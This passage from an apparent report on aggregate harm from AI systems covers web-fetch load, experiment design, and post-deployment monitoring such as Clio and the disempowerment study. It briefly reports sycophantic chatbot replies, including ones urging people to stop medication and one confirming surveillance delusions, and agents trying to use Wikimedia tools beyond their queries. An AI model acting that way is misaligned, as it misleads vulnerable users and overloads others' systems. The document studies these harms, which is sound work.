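The six requests from xAI arrive in parallel, even when the page loads normally. They came from about 1,260 networks and used a new address almost every time, so a site could not easily recognise them as one visitor. xAI's fetcher requests the whole page, but its service uses only the first half megabyte. For a two-megabyte page, six requests would make the site send about 12 megabytes for an answer based on half a megabyte.

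These results are a snapshot of how a few services behaved on two new websites. The companies may treat established sites differently, and Anthropic changed its fetcher's behaviour during the study.

### What stored copies save, and what they cost

Reusing fetched pages can greatly reduce the load. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all answered one customer's question from a page they had fetched for another customer. Suppose users of one service ask about a page 1,000 times a day at even intervals. Without reuse, the service would send 1,000 requests. If it kept each copy for 30 minutes, it would send at most 48, and if it kept each copy for a day, it would send one.

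Reuse saves much less for a page that someone asks about once a week, because the service has to fetch it every time. It therefore helps most with popular pages, which the site's own cache can already supply with little work, and does little to reduce requests for rarely visited pages, which take the site more work to serve. Only the companies know how many of their users' questions involve each kind of page, so nobody outside can calculate the overall saving.

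In a separate test of consumer apps, Claude, ChatGPT and Mistral's app reused pages across users, while the DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta apps fetched the page again each time.

Users get older information in exchange for the lower load. Chen and colleagues asked four services for the values of public counters that change every few seconds or minutes. Google's answers were almost always current, while OpenAI's were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. If the museum closed early for a holiday, some people would still get the usual hours.

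A website can state how long others may reuse a saved copy of a page, but the services largely ignored such instructions. On 17 October, Anthropic's service began fetching a page again for every question if the test site had marked it as not to be stored. This follows the site's instruction but also sends it more requests. A service can download less by asking the server whether the page has changed, because the server sends only a brief reply if it hasn't. None of the three developer services did this, so each new visit downloaded the whole page.

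The services also store failures. After a page returned an error, Anthropic's service did not try it again for the rest of the test, up to about 11 hours, and kept reporting to users that the page was broken. This would somewhat reduce the load on a site that fails under heavy traffic, but it could also turn readers away for hours after the site recovered.

*Semantics Delivery Network* (2026) proposes shared caches that reuse passages across similar questions, which could reduce fetches from websites even when no two questions are identical. The proposal faces the same trade-off, because a cache that reuses text too readily hides new information, and one that reuses it too rarely sends the load back to the websites.

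### Evidence from libraries, archives and small sites

Libraries and research databases are especially exposed to automated requests because they hold large numbers of pages that few people visit. In *University libraries are being swarmed by AI bots*, a report for the Canadian broadcaster CBC, Maimann (2026) describes scrapers that slow or crash academic library websites. Stroshane (2026) notes in *Bots Attacking & Scraping Library Catalogs* that the American Library Association has received reports of bots searching library catalogues. A catalogue search takes more computing than serving a stored page because the server has to work out each new result. Disguised bots sent nearly a million requests a day, or about 11 per second, to a small research database at Pratt Institute in New York.

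It is easier to show that visitors are bots than that they work for AI companies. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) examines the Community Science Institute, which publishes data on water quality in New York State. The researchers estimated that AI bots accounted for 80% to 95% of its website's traffic over 20 days and found that the load slowed the site for people. They reasoned that a regional site would not have so many human readers around the world. This is good evidence of automation, but the requests could have come from any kind of scraper.

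Wikimedia said in an October 2026 statement that agents from OpenAI had possibly contributed to disruptions on its sites (reported in Greig, *Wikimedia Foundation*, 2026). The agents sent millions of requests, including hundreds of thousands to the query service of Wikidata, a free database of facts. During an outage of that service in May, half of outside queries timed out and six servers supplied data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026).

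The totals alone don't show whether the agents caused the outage, because load depends on timing. 300,000 queries would average about seven a minute if spread evenly over a month, but 83 a second if they all arrived within an hour. The agents also tried to use Wikimedia's tools to reach other websites, but a reviewer would reject even one such attempt, so only the ordinary queries fit the definition of aggregate harm.

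Companies that sell protection against bots publish much larger numbers, but these are weak evidence. Pogorelec reports that one of them, DataDome, saw AI agent traffic on its network rise 41.5% in the third quarter of 2026, to nearly 25 billion requests. DataDome benefits if website owners worry about bots. Its figures cover only its own network, so new customers or better detection could explain some of the growth. They also measure requests rather than load, so a page served from a nearby cache counts as much as a slow database search. A site's own logs are better evidence of its load, although the sites that publish them are probably among the worst affected.

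### Why each requester sees a trivial cost

Suppose a fetch that misses the cache costs the museum a hundredth of a cent. Anyone who wants the opening hours would gladly pay that. If agents make three million such fetches in a month, the museum's bill rises by $300. The users don't receive that bill, and any one of them who decided not to ask would save the museum only a hundredth of a cent.

PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) reports that Amazon's AI search crawler was reading 117,000 pages a day from PatronView, a 1.5-million-page database of charitable donors. That is only about 1.4 pages per second, and at that pace the crawler would need 13 days to read the site once. Amazon's engineers might think this speed is considerate, but the site's owner has to serve all the crawlers at once, and counted 214 bot page loads for every human one.

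A company can even gain by adding to the load. Sending six requests for one page may get the user a faster answer if the service uses the first reply, though xAI has not explained its reasons. The website pays for the five extra requests. Khattar and Kostakis point out that readers' small donations have long paid for Wikipedia's servers.

### When the scarce resource is people's time

A group of volunteers cannot expand as quickly as a company can add computing capacity by buying more servers. Data Phoenix describes a flood of AI-written drafts on Wikipedia, ranging from gibberish to plausible text full of invented facts. An editor can reject gibberish in seconds, but has to check the references in a plausible draft. A draft with invented facts would fail review even if it were the only one submitted, but sound drafts also take time to check, and enough of them would delay the editors' other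 work. The German social courts have a similar problem with AI-generated claims.

An open-source project that receives more reports of security flaws can end up confirming fewer real ones, because its maintainers, who are often volunteers, have limited time to check them. In a hypothetical example, a project's maintainers can check ten reports a week. They receive eight, of which two describe real flaws, and they find both. AI tools then make it easier to search the code, and the project receives 20 reports a week, of which three describe real flaws. If the maintainers can't tell in advance which reports are correct, they check ten at random and find an average of 1.5 real flaws a week, while the backlog grows by ten reports a week.

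Each of the extra reports might be careful and sent in good faith. But checking a report takes far longer than sending one, and each sender sees only their own. People who use the same model to search the same code are also likely to report the same flaws, because copies of a model behave similarly. A web cache can answer a repeated request with very little computation, but a maintainer has to read a differently worded report before recognising it as a duplicate.

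## Experiments that detect small and indirect effects

Website logs and surveys of users' opinions or loneliness can't show what the results would have been without AI. To estimate that, researchers compare people, regions or websites that have the AI with similar ones that don't. Aggregate harm is difficult to detect this way because the effect on each person is usually tiny and often reaches the comparison group too. For example, AI agents' requests can slow a website for everyone who uses it, including people who don't use the agents.

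### How many people an experiment needs

In the simplest experiment, researchers randomly assign n people to each of two groups and compare the average outcomes. The averages will differ a little by chance even if the AI does nothing. In standard deviations of the outcome, the typical chance difference (the standard error) is √(2/n). Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The effect, d, then has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, where 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the chance of detection. Solving for n gives

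n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of people.

| Effect (standard deviations) | People per group | People per group if earlier answers explain 80% of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 170 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 310 |
| 0.034 | 13,600 | 2,700 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 31,000 |

The last column applies when researchers put the same questions to people before the experiment. If those answers explain 80% of the variation in the later ones, only the other 20% acts as noise, and the experiment needs only a fifth as many people. The effect of 0.034 is the one Velez and colleagues found for covert persuasion. Their standard error was 0.018. Comparing the same people without using background data would have given a standard error of about 0.040, so the background data must have explained roughly 80% of the variation. Even so, a true effect of 0.034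 had only about an even chance of reaching the usual threshold for significance.

A large provider has more than enough users for such groups, but its ordinary product tests can still miss these harms. These tests mostly compare what the software records, such as clicks, ratings and time spent. Opinions and loneliness don't appear in those records, and few users answer surveys.

An effect can also become too small to detect when it is averaged over people who never encountered its cause. In the rent-control example, with support spread evenly along the hundred-point scale, the worrying shift of one point is about 0.035 standard deviations. Detecting it takes about 13,000 people per group who ask about the policy. If the provider compares all the users it assigned, including the 98% who never ask, the average effect is one-fiftieth as large and each group has to be 2,500 times larger. That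 is about 33 million people per group, and the chatbot has only 50 million users. The provider can avoid this by analysing only the people who ask, provided that it has thought to check rent control and that the version of the model doesn't influence who asks.

When an experiment with too few people does find a significant effect, the estimate is also likely to be too large, as Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*. With 1,000 people per group, for example, a difference has to exceed 0.088 standard deviations to be significant. A true effect of 0.034 would either go undetected or look more than two and a half times its real size. Projecting that estimate to everyone the model reaches would multiply the error by the number of people.

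### When the effect reaches both groups

Suppose a provider tests an agent on half its users, and the agent sends six requests for each page instead of one. The extra requests slow down a museum's website for everyone. Because both groups wait longer, comparing them shows no harm, and it may even show a benefit if the agent uses whichever reply arrives first.

The same thing happens whenever spillover reaches the comparison group:

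measured difference = (direct effect + spillover on users) − spillover on non-users

If an AI tool's indirect effects are equal in the treatment and control groups, they cancel when the groups are compared, however large they are. For example, a test of a writing tool on a social network would miss most of the tool's influence if people in both groups read the edited posts.

Spillover can also make an effect look too large. For example, 200 people might apply for 100 jobs, and half of the applicants might get an AI tool that improves their letters. If 60 of the tool's users and 40 of the others are hired, the tool seems to raise a person's chance of getting a job by 20 percentage points, but giving it to all 200 would create no extra jobs.

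To measure spillover directly, researchers need something that affects some people but not their friends. In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) found that rainfall changed the emotional content of Facebook users' posts and also that of posts by their friends in cities where it was dry. Such natural experiments are rarely available for AI because a new model often reaches everyone at about the same time, so the provider usually has to create the difference in exposure itself.

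### Randomizing whole regions, schools or websites

One solution is to assign whole clusters, such as regions or schools, so that most of the spillover stays on one side of the comparison. The price is a larger experiment. People in the same region resemble one another, so each additional person from that region adds less information. The intracluster correlation (ICC) measures this resemblance as the share of the outcome's variance that lies between clusters. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard correction, which multiplies the ordinary sample size by the design effect:

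design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of people measured in each cluster. With 1,000 people per region and an ICC of 0.01, the design effect is about 11. An effect of 0.034 standard deviations now takes about 149,000 people per arm, in 149 regions, instead of 13,600. Measuring 100 people per region reduces the total to 27,000 but raises the number of regions to 270.

Surveying more people cannot make up for a shortage of regions. At an ICC of 0.01, a region provides no more information than 100 independent people would, however many people are surveyed. The same limit applies to correlated advisers. The experiment therefore needs at least 136 regions per arm, and the United States has only 50 states. Earlier measurements help here too. Rutterford and colleagues call them arguably the strongest factor for reducing the ICC.

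This design works better for measuring load on websites because there are so many sites. A provider could reuse stored pages for a random half of the sites, fetch pages afresh for the other half, and compare response times. Requests to one site hardly affect another unless the two share a server. Effects on opinion spread more easily between groups because people have online friends in other regions. Spillovers of either kind usually make the two groups more alike, so the experiment understates the effect.

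Researchers can measure spillover as well as contain it if they vary the share of people who get the AI in each region. Suppose average support for a policy is 50.0 points in regions where nobody has a new chatbot. In regions where 80% of people have it, support is 50.5 among users and 50.3 among everyone else. An ordinary test comparing users with non-users within those regions would find an effect of 0.2 points. Comparing the two groups of regions would show that support rose by 0.46 points overall, and by 0.3 points among people who never used the chatbot.

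### Staggered rollouts and difference-in-differences

A provider that plans to release a feature everywhere can still measure its effects by randomizing the order in which regions get it. Each region then supplies measurements from before and after its start date, which recovers some of the precision lost by assigning whole regions. *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts* (Xiong, Athey and colleagues, 2019) derives how fast such a release should go. If the feature has an effect only in the periods when it is in use, the best share of regions to have it in period t of T is (2t − 1)/(2T). With four periods, that means 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5%. If effects carry over into later periods, the release should start more slowly and speed up in the middle.

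Researchers outside the company rarely control the order, but they can use a release that happened to reach some places first. The usual method is difference-in-differences:

1. Measure the outcome before the release, both where the feature will arrive and in a comparison group.
2. Measure both again afterwards.
3. Calculate the change in each group.
4. Subtract the comparison group's change from the other group's change.

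The first subtraction removes lasting differences between the groups, and the second removes anything that affected both equally, such as a holiday. The Change.org study used Australia, which got the petition tool later, as its comparison group. The method depends on the two groups changing by the same amount if the feature had not been introduced, an assumption called parallel trends. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the feature, so they check whether the groups followed similar trends before it was introduced.

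### AI Overviews and traffic to Wikipedia

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) applies this method to AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. A good summary helps the person searching, but a website loses a visit each time the summary is enough for someone. Google began testing the feature in the United States on 22 March 2024, launched it for all American users on 15 May, and extended it to countries including India, Japan, Indonesia and Brazil on 15 August.

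Wikipedia's public page counts don't show where readers live, so the researchers used language as a stand-in for location. They compared 52,262 articles on the English Wikipedia, where many readers are American, with the same articles in Hindi, Japanese, Indonesian and Portuguese.

| Average daily views per article | Before 22 March | 22 March to 14 August | Change in views | Change in per cent |
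|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,458 | 1,216 | −242 | −16.6% |
| Other four languages | 153 | 133 | −21 | −13.5% |

Subtracting 21 from 242 leaves a loss of 221 views per article, or 15%, which was the study's original headline result. This subtraction assumes that, without AI Overviews, English articles would have lost the same number of views as the others. If they had instead lost the same percentage, they would have fallen to about 1,261 views anyway, and AI Overviews would account for a drop of only 3.5%. Under that second assumption, the estimated loss across all the English articles shrinks from 11.5 million views a day to about 2.3 million.

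Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan preferred to count views because publishers earn money per view, and they reported the 3.5% as a check. The percentage version seems more believable, since a seasonal dip would hardly take as many views from an article with 153 daily readers as from one with 1,458.

They later revised the study to use percentage changes and count only visits from search. The new comparison groups were the German and French editions, with about half a million matched articles each and data up to December 2024. Search visits to English articles fell by 5.5% relative to German articles and 4.8% relative to French ones.

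These estimates pass several checks. Over the five months before the launch, English traffic did not drift significantly away from German or French traffic. The researchers also found no significant drop when they pretended that the launch had happened in March. Finally, they tested how sensitive the result is to violations of the parallel trends assumption. The drop remains statistically significant if the editions drifted apart each month by up to 40% (German) or 35% (French) of the largest monthly drift before the launch. If the full drift had recurred every month, it could therefore explain the result.

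The effect on a search that shows a summary is probably much larger than 5%, because many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States and audits cited in the study found AI Overviews on only about 18% of searches. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a randomized field experiment in which the summaries reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. According to ISB's *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, people in that experiment did not search more to compensate. The two results are compatible because the experiment measured how searchers respond to the feature, while the Wikipedia study measured one site's loss across all its search traffic.

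### Taking AI away

Once nearly everyone uses AI, researchers can no longer study its effects by introducing it to new users, but they can pay some users to stop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of participants.

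During the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.028). People in the fourteen-day group also reported more in-person contact with others (0.18), and their working time did not change significantly. When asked how their social lives had changed, 7.7% mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. If this shift explains the larger fall in loneliness, their earlier AI use was a clear case of aggregate harm. There is nothing wrong with a chatbot suggesting a good recipe, but a user who always asks it has fewer reasons to call a relative.

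Two weeks after people could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 (p = 0.016). Only 442 people answered this later survey, and the researchers analysed it differently, so the result doesn't show that the effect grew. The fourteen-day group also still reported using AI less, so it doesn't show that the benefit survives a full return to AI. ChatGPT records showed no significant difference in use, but only about half the original participants shared them.

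The study has other limitations. The researchers planned it to detect effects of 0.3 or more, so the smaller effects they found may be exaggerated. The final survey was completed by 86% of the fourteen-day group but only 74% of the one-day group, probably because people earned $80 for fourteen days without AI and $5.71 for one. Adjusting for drop-out gave similar results, but no adjustment can rule out that lonelier people left one group more often. Participants also knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness.

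Withdrawal experiments cannot detect effects that depend on everyone else's use. Someone who gives up AI for two weeks still visits websites that other people's agents have slowed down. If a help forum closed because its members switched to chatbots, it won't reopen for one returning user. A participant's friends may be busy with their own assistants, in which case the study understates what people would gain if everyone used AI less. An employee without AI may also fall behind colleagues who have it, which makes giving it up look worse than it would if the whole office stopped.

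Effects can also persist after people stop using AI. An opinion that a chatbot changed last year will probably outlast a two-week break, and a lost skill may take months to return. Withdrawing AI from whole schools or offices would capture more of the shared effects, but the design effect would then apply.

### Testing many outcomes

Measuring more outcomes helps researchers catch harms they didn't predict, but it also raises the chance of a false alarm. If they test 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level and the AI affects none of them, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each result needs a p-value of 0.0025 or lower, which nearly doubles the number of people needed.

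The Holm correction is a little less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. The deactivation study had three primary outcomes, and neither emotional state nor general well-being changed significantly. Under a Holm correction across all three, loneliness during the experiment would have needed a p-value below 0.017 and would have missed that threshold. Zhao and colleagues didn't apply the correction because they had registered loneliness in advance as a separate prediction. That choice is legitimate, but the result is more fragile than readers might assume from the headline.

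For several secondary outcomes, the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive findings. This suits a search for possible harms, where missing a problem is worse than raising a few false alarms. A second experiment can then test the positive findings.

Committing to predictions in advance also makes it clear when they fail. In *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026) used a Holm correction to test three predictions about ChatGPT's visits to a website. The prediction in the title failed, and they reported this along with nine departures from their plan. However, they had stored the plan in a private repository, so outsiders can't verify it.

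### The ethics of experiments on users

The best-known dispute about such experiments concerns one in which Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week in January 2012 (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*). For some users, each post containing a positive word had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out whenever the feed loaded. For others, the same happened to posts with negative words. Comparison groups lost a similar number of posts at random.

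People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words, a drop of 0.1 percentage points, or 0.02 standard deviations. The experiment had about 155,000 people in each group, enough to detect this drop easily. The paper reports its smallest effect as 0.001 standard deviations and argues that even an effect that small matters at Facebook's scale. That figure looks like a misprint, because the reported test statistic implies about 0.01, and detecting 0.001 would take nearly 16 million people per group. The study counted words, which are only a rough guide to how people felt.

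According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected that participants had agreed only to Facebook's terms of service and that no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked on the study, decided that its review board had no role because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. Verma, the journal's editor, responded in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014) that American rules on research with human subjects did not bind Facebook because it was a private company. But Verma added that Facebook's practices might still have fallen short of obtaining informed consent and allowing participants to opt out.

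In Facebook's defence, companies constantly change their products without asking, and when everyone gets a change at once, nobody learns whether it does harm. A randomized test exposes fewer people and measures the effect. But Facebook was deliberately testing whether it could alter people's emotions, and nobody could decline. An experiment large enough to detect a tiny average effect will also include people who react badly. If one person in 10,000 has a serious reaction, a group of 155,000 will include about 15 such people.

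Asking for consent can distort an experiment's results, because people who know about the experiment may behave differently. Velez and colleagues asked for it anyway, and review boards at two universities classed their design as exempt.

A provider can avoid part of the problem by removing a suspected influence instead of adding one. To test the rent-control answer, it could give a more neutral version to half the people who ask and the usual reply to the other half. Keeping some users on an older model for comparison works in a similar way. The experiment still needs the same number of people, but it doesn't expose anyone to an influence they would otherwise have escaped.

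## Monitoring after release

Monitoring continues for as long as people use a model, whereas an experiment usually ends within weeks and tests a few outcomes on one group of people. Monitoring can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Its main sources of evidence are the provider's usage logs, user reports, public posts, and the records of affected third parties such as websites and courts. These sources rarely include a comparison group, so monitoring is better at showing that something has changed than at showing why.

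### Counting conversations without people reading them

Usage logs contain the requests people make and the replies they get, so they are the best source for the exposure rate. In the rent-control example, the provider could count the people who ask about the policy. But conversations contain medical details and business secrets, and no team could read millions of messages a day.

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built to deal with this:

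1. A model summarises each conversation by answering a set question, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out private details.
2. An algorithm compares the summaries' embeddings, as the Change.org study did with petitions, and groups similar ones.
3. The system discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
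5. A model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

Analysts see the descriptions and the size of each group, but not the conversations. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, the system put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final descriptions. However, the privacy layers do not guarantee privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents an attack that extracts private information from such summaries.

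Discarding small groups matters little for detecting aggregate harm, which involves large numbers of people. A bigger problem is that grouping conversations by topic doesn't reveal a slant in the replies. Conversations about rent control would appear as a harmless group with a title like "explain housing policy", and the provider would have to score the replies separately to discover that they all slightly favour rent control.

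Grouping conversations revealed many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic, a pattern no reviewer could have seen in a single conversation. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, found a coordinated spam operation and removed the accounts. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the privacy check, and a few authorised employees can read flagged conversations. The accounts were part of one plan, so this was a split task rather than aggregate harm, but the same method would also show unrelated people making similar requests.

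Tamkin and colleagues' published results exclude business customers and people who use the model through other companies' software. Agents often run through such software, so consumer logs contain little information about the load agents create.

### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to look for conversations that might weaken people's own judgement, which they call disempowerment. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out conversations where the question hardly arises, such as coding help. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" in three categories:

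- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, for example because the model confirms a conspiracy theory.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user lets the model decide what is right or wrong, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a partner messages exactly as the model wrote them.

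Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe in at least one category, compared with under 1% of those about software development. At the observed rate of severe reality distortion, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily.

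These figures measure the potential for harm, because the researchers could see what users and the model wrote but not what users did next. They found signs in 0.048% of conversations that someone had adopted a false belief and acted on it, and signs in 0.018% that someone had done something that didn't reflect their values, such as sending a message they then regretted. The true rates are probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to say that its advice went wrong.

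Some of the cases would also fail a review on their own, and these count as rare failures. In one severe pattern, for example, the model used words like "CONFIRMED" when users claimed that intelligence services were following them.

Aggregate harm is more likely in the mild cases, such as a user who asks whether to send a message now and gets a sensible answer. Mild action distortion would occur in about 2.1 million of the 100 million daily conversations. Someone who asks such questions every day for years might lose confidence in their own decisions, but the study can't show whether this happens, because it rated each conversation separately and did not follow users over time. A commenter on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a LessWrong post about the study, asks how anyone would score good advice that slowly weakens the habit of deciding for oneself, and suspects that most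 conversations might be like this.

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics does not fully explain the increase.

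But a change in which conversations people rate might explain the increase. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 rated conversations are of this kind and 500 are complaints about failed tasks. If a better model prevents 400 of those complaints, the share rises from 4% to 6.7%, even though the number of conversations of this kind stays the same. The researchers could not rule out this explanation or several others, including that users had become more willing to discuss their troubles.

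In all three categories, users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Users who showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgement gave below-average ratings, but those who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave above-average ones. A provider that monitored only user satisfaction would therefore mistake much of this problem for success.

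### When most flags are wrong

A classifier that looks accurate can give a badly wrong count when the thing it counts is rare. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and the classifier detects 90% of the harmful conversations but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 900 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

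Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, or about 8%. A provider that reported the raw count would overstate the harm elevenfold. If it knows both error rates, it can correct the figure:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example, the estimated share of harmful conversations is (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or 0.001. Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade text. When harm is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. If the classifier flagged 0.9% of harmless conversations but the provider assumed 1%, the estimate would be negative.

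Checking a sample of the flags by hand is often more practical. Suppose reviewers read 500 randomly chosen flagged conversations and find that 41, or 8.2%, are harmful. Applying that share to all 10,890 flags gives about 893 harmful conversations, and dividing by the 90% detection rate gives about 990 in the whole million. With sampling error, the 95% range is about 700 to 1,300.

The detection rate is harder to check, because the 100 missed cases are spread among 989,110 conversations that the classifier did not flag. Reviewers sampling these at random would have to read nearly 10,000, on average, to find one missed case.

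*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find more of the rare posts that violate policy. Pinterest has used the method daily for over a year. It gives posts that look risky a higher chance of selection, then reduces their weight in proportion. A post with ten times the usual chance of selection counts one-tenth as much, so the estimate remains unbiased. The method also counts views instead of posts, because a bad post that a million people see matters more than one that nobody sees. A language model labels the selected posts, and the team checks its labels against the majority verdict of three people.

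Checking a model's output by hand can considerably change the estimates based on it. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), researchers used a language model to look for signs that people were vulnerable in 2,977 British police logs. Correcting for errors that human reviewers found lowered the estimated rate of every type of vulnerability, and the ranges around the estimates for the rarer types remained wide.

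In the disempowerment study, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human rating. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since it counts a moderate case rated "severe" as agreement. The model rated only 0.076% of conversations as severe reality distortion, so its false-alarm rate for that rating must be far below the 1% in the example above. Yet even a rate of 0.04% would mean that about half of those ratings were wrong. The study's error bars cover only random variation in which conversations were sampled, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

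Classifier errors can also create or hide a trend. In the example with a million conversations, doubling the true rate would raise the number of flags by only 8%. If the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 1.1%, perhaps after an update to the classifier, the number of flags would rise by 9%. Dobi and colleagues therefore check a sudden increase before accepting it as real. They label the same posts again, and experts review the ones that influence the result most.

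### Total harm and harm per use

Even an accurate count of harmful conversations can't show whether a model is becoming more harmful, because the count also rises when more people use it. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate harm and exposure separately and compare two periods. Their main example is Americans' conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm, which they count as harmful if the chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or fails to discourage them. A reviewer would reject any one of these replies, but the same calculation also applies to harm that builds up from individually acceptable actions.

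| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | down 44% |

Mengesha and colleagues estimated that total harm rose while harm per use fell. They applied OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots. OpenAI stated that 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and it reported how often its models responded well. It measured response quality on especially challenging conversations, so 60% is probably too high an estimate of the share of harmful responses in ordinary ones. The direction of change is more believable than the levels, because a bias that affects both years equally cancels out of the comparison. After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers gave a 59% probability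 that use rose while harm per use fell, and a 10% probability that both rose. In the remaining 32% of their simulations, at least one trend was too flat to classify.

In the AI Incident Database, which collects mostly news stories, the number of matching entries rose from two to twelve, although the estimated harm did not double. Mengesha and colleagues note that such databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent gradual, diffuse ones. This makes them especially poor at revealing aggregate harm.

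Harm per use is the right figure for judging whether a new model or safeguard works, since it doesn't change merely because more people sign up. How much help people need, and whether a provider should restrict a feature until it is safer, depend on the total harm. A crisis line, for instance, has to plan for the number of people in trouble, even if the average conversation goes well.

A provider might set a trigger, a measured value at which it must pause, limit or change a deployment. A trigger based only on harm per use would not go off in this example, despite 1.6 million more harmful conversations. But a trigger based only on total harm could penalise a provider for attracting users from a more dangerous product. Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis should subtract any harm that the AI prevents by replacing something worse.

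Tracking both use and harm per use can also help in choosing a response. If both are rising, the problem is urgent. If use is falling but harm per use is rising, the remaining users may need targeted protection. If both are falling, the existing measures can probably continue.

Some aggregate harms are hard to measure as harm per use. On the museum's busy server, each extra request slows the others, so harm per use depends on total use. When a field of research loses variety, no single answer causes a measurable share of the harm. The proportion of researchers who choose the most common method is a more useful measure of that loss.

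### Pooling reports from users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. Users posted examples online, including replies that encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, argue that this informal reporting worked partly by luck, because the problem affected nearly everyone and produced funny or shocking screenshots. Posts about a less striking flaw that affected only a small group would not spread in the same way.

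One proposal is a permanent system with three parts. People report specific experiences with one AI product. An administrator pools the reports and looks for patterns; this could be the provider, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. If the reports meet a preset condition, the administrator takes a preset action, such as returning to the previous version.

Monitoring after release differs from an ordinary complaints desk because it pools reports. The American consumer finance regulator forwards each complaint to the bank concerned and requires a response, but the researchers know of no enforcement or new law that came from its complaints as a whole. The American vaccine-safety system, by contrast, looks for side effects that appear unusually often across many reports, and has discovered several that way.

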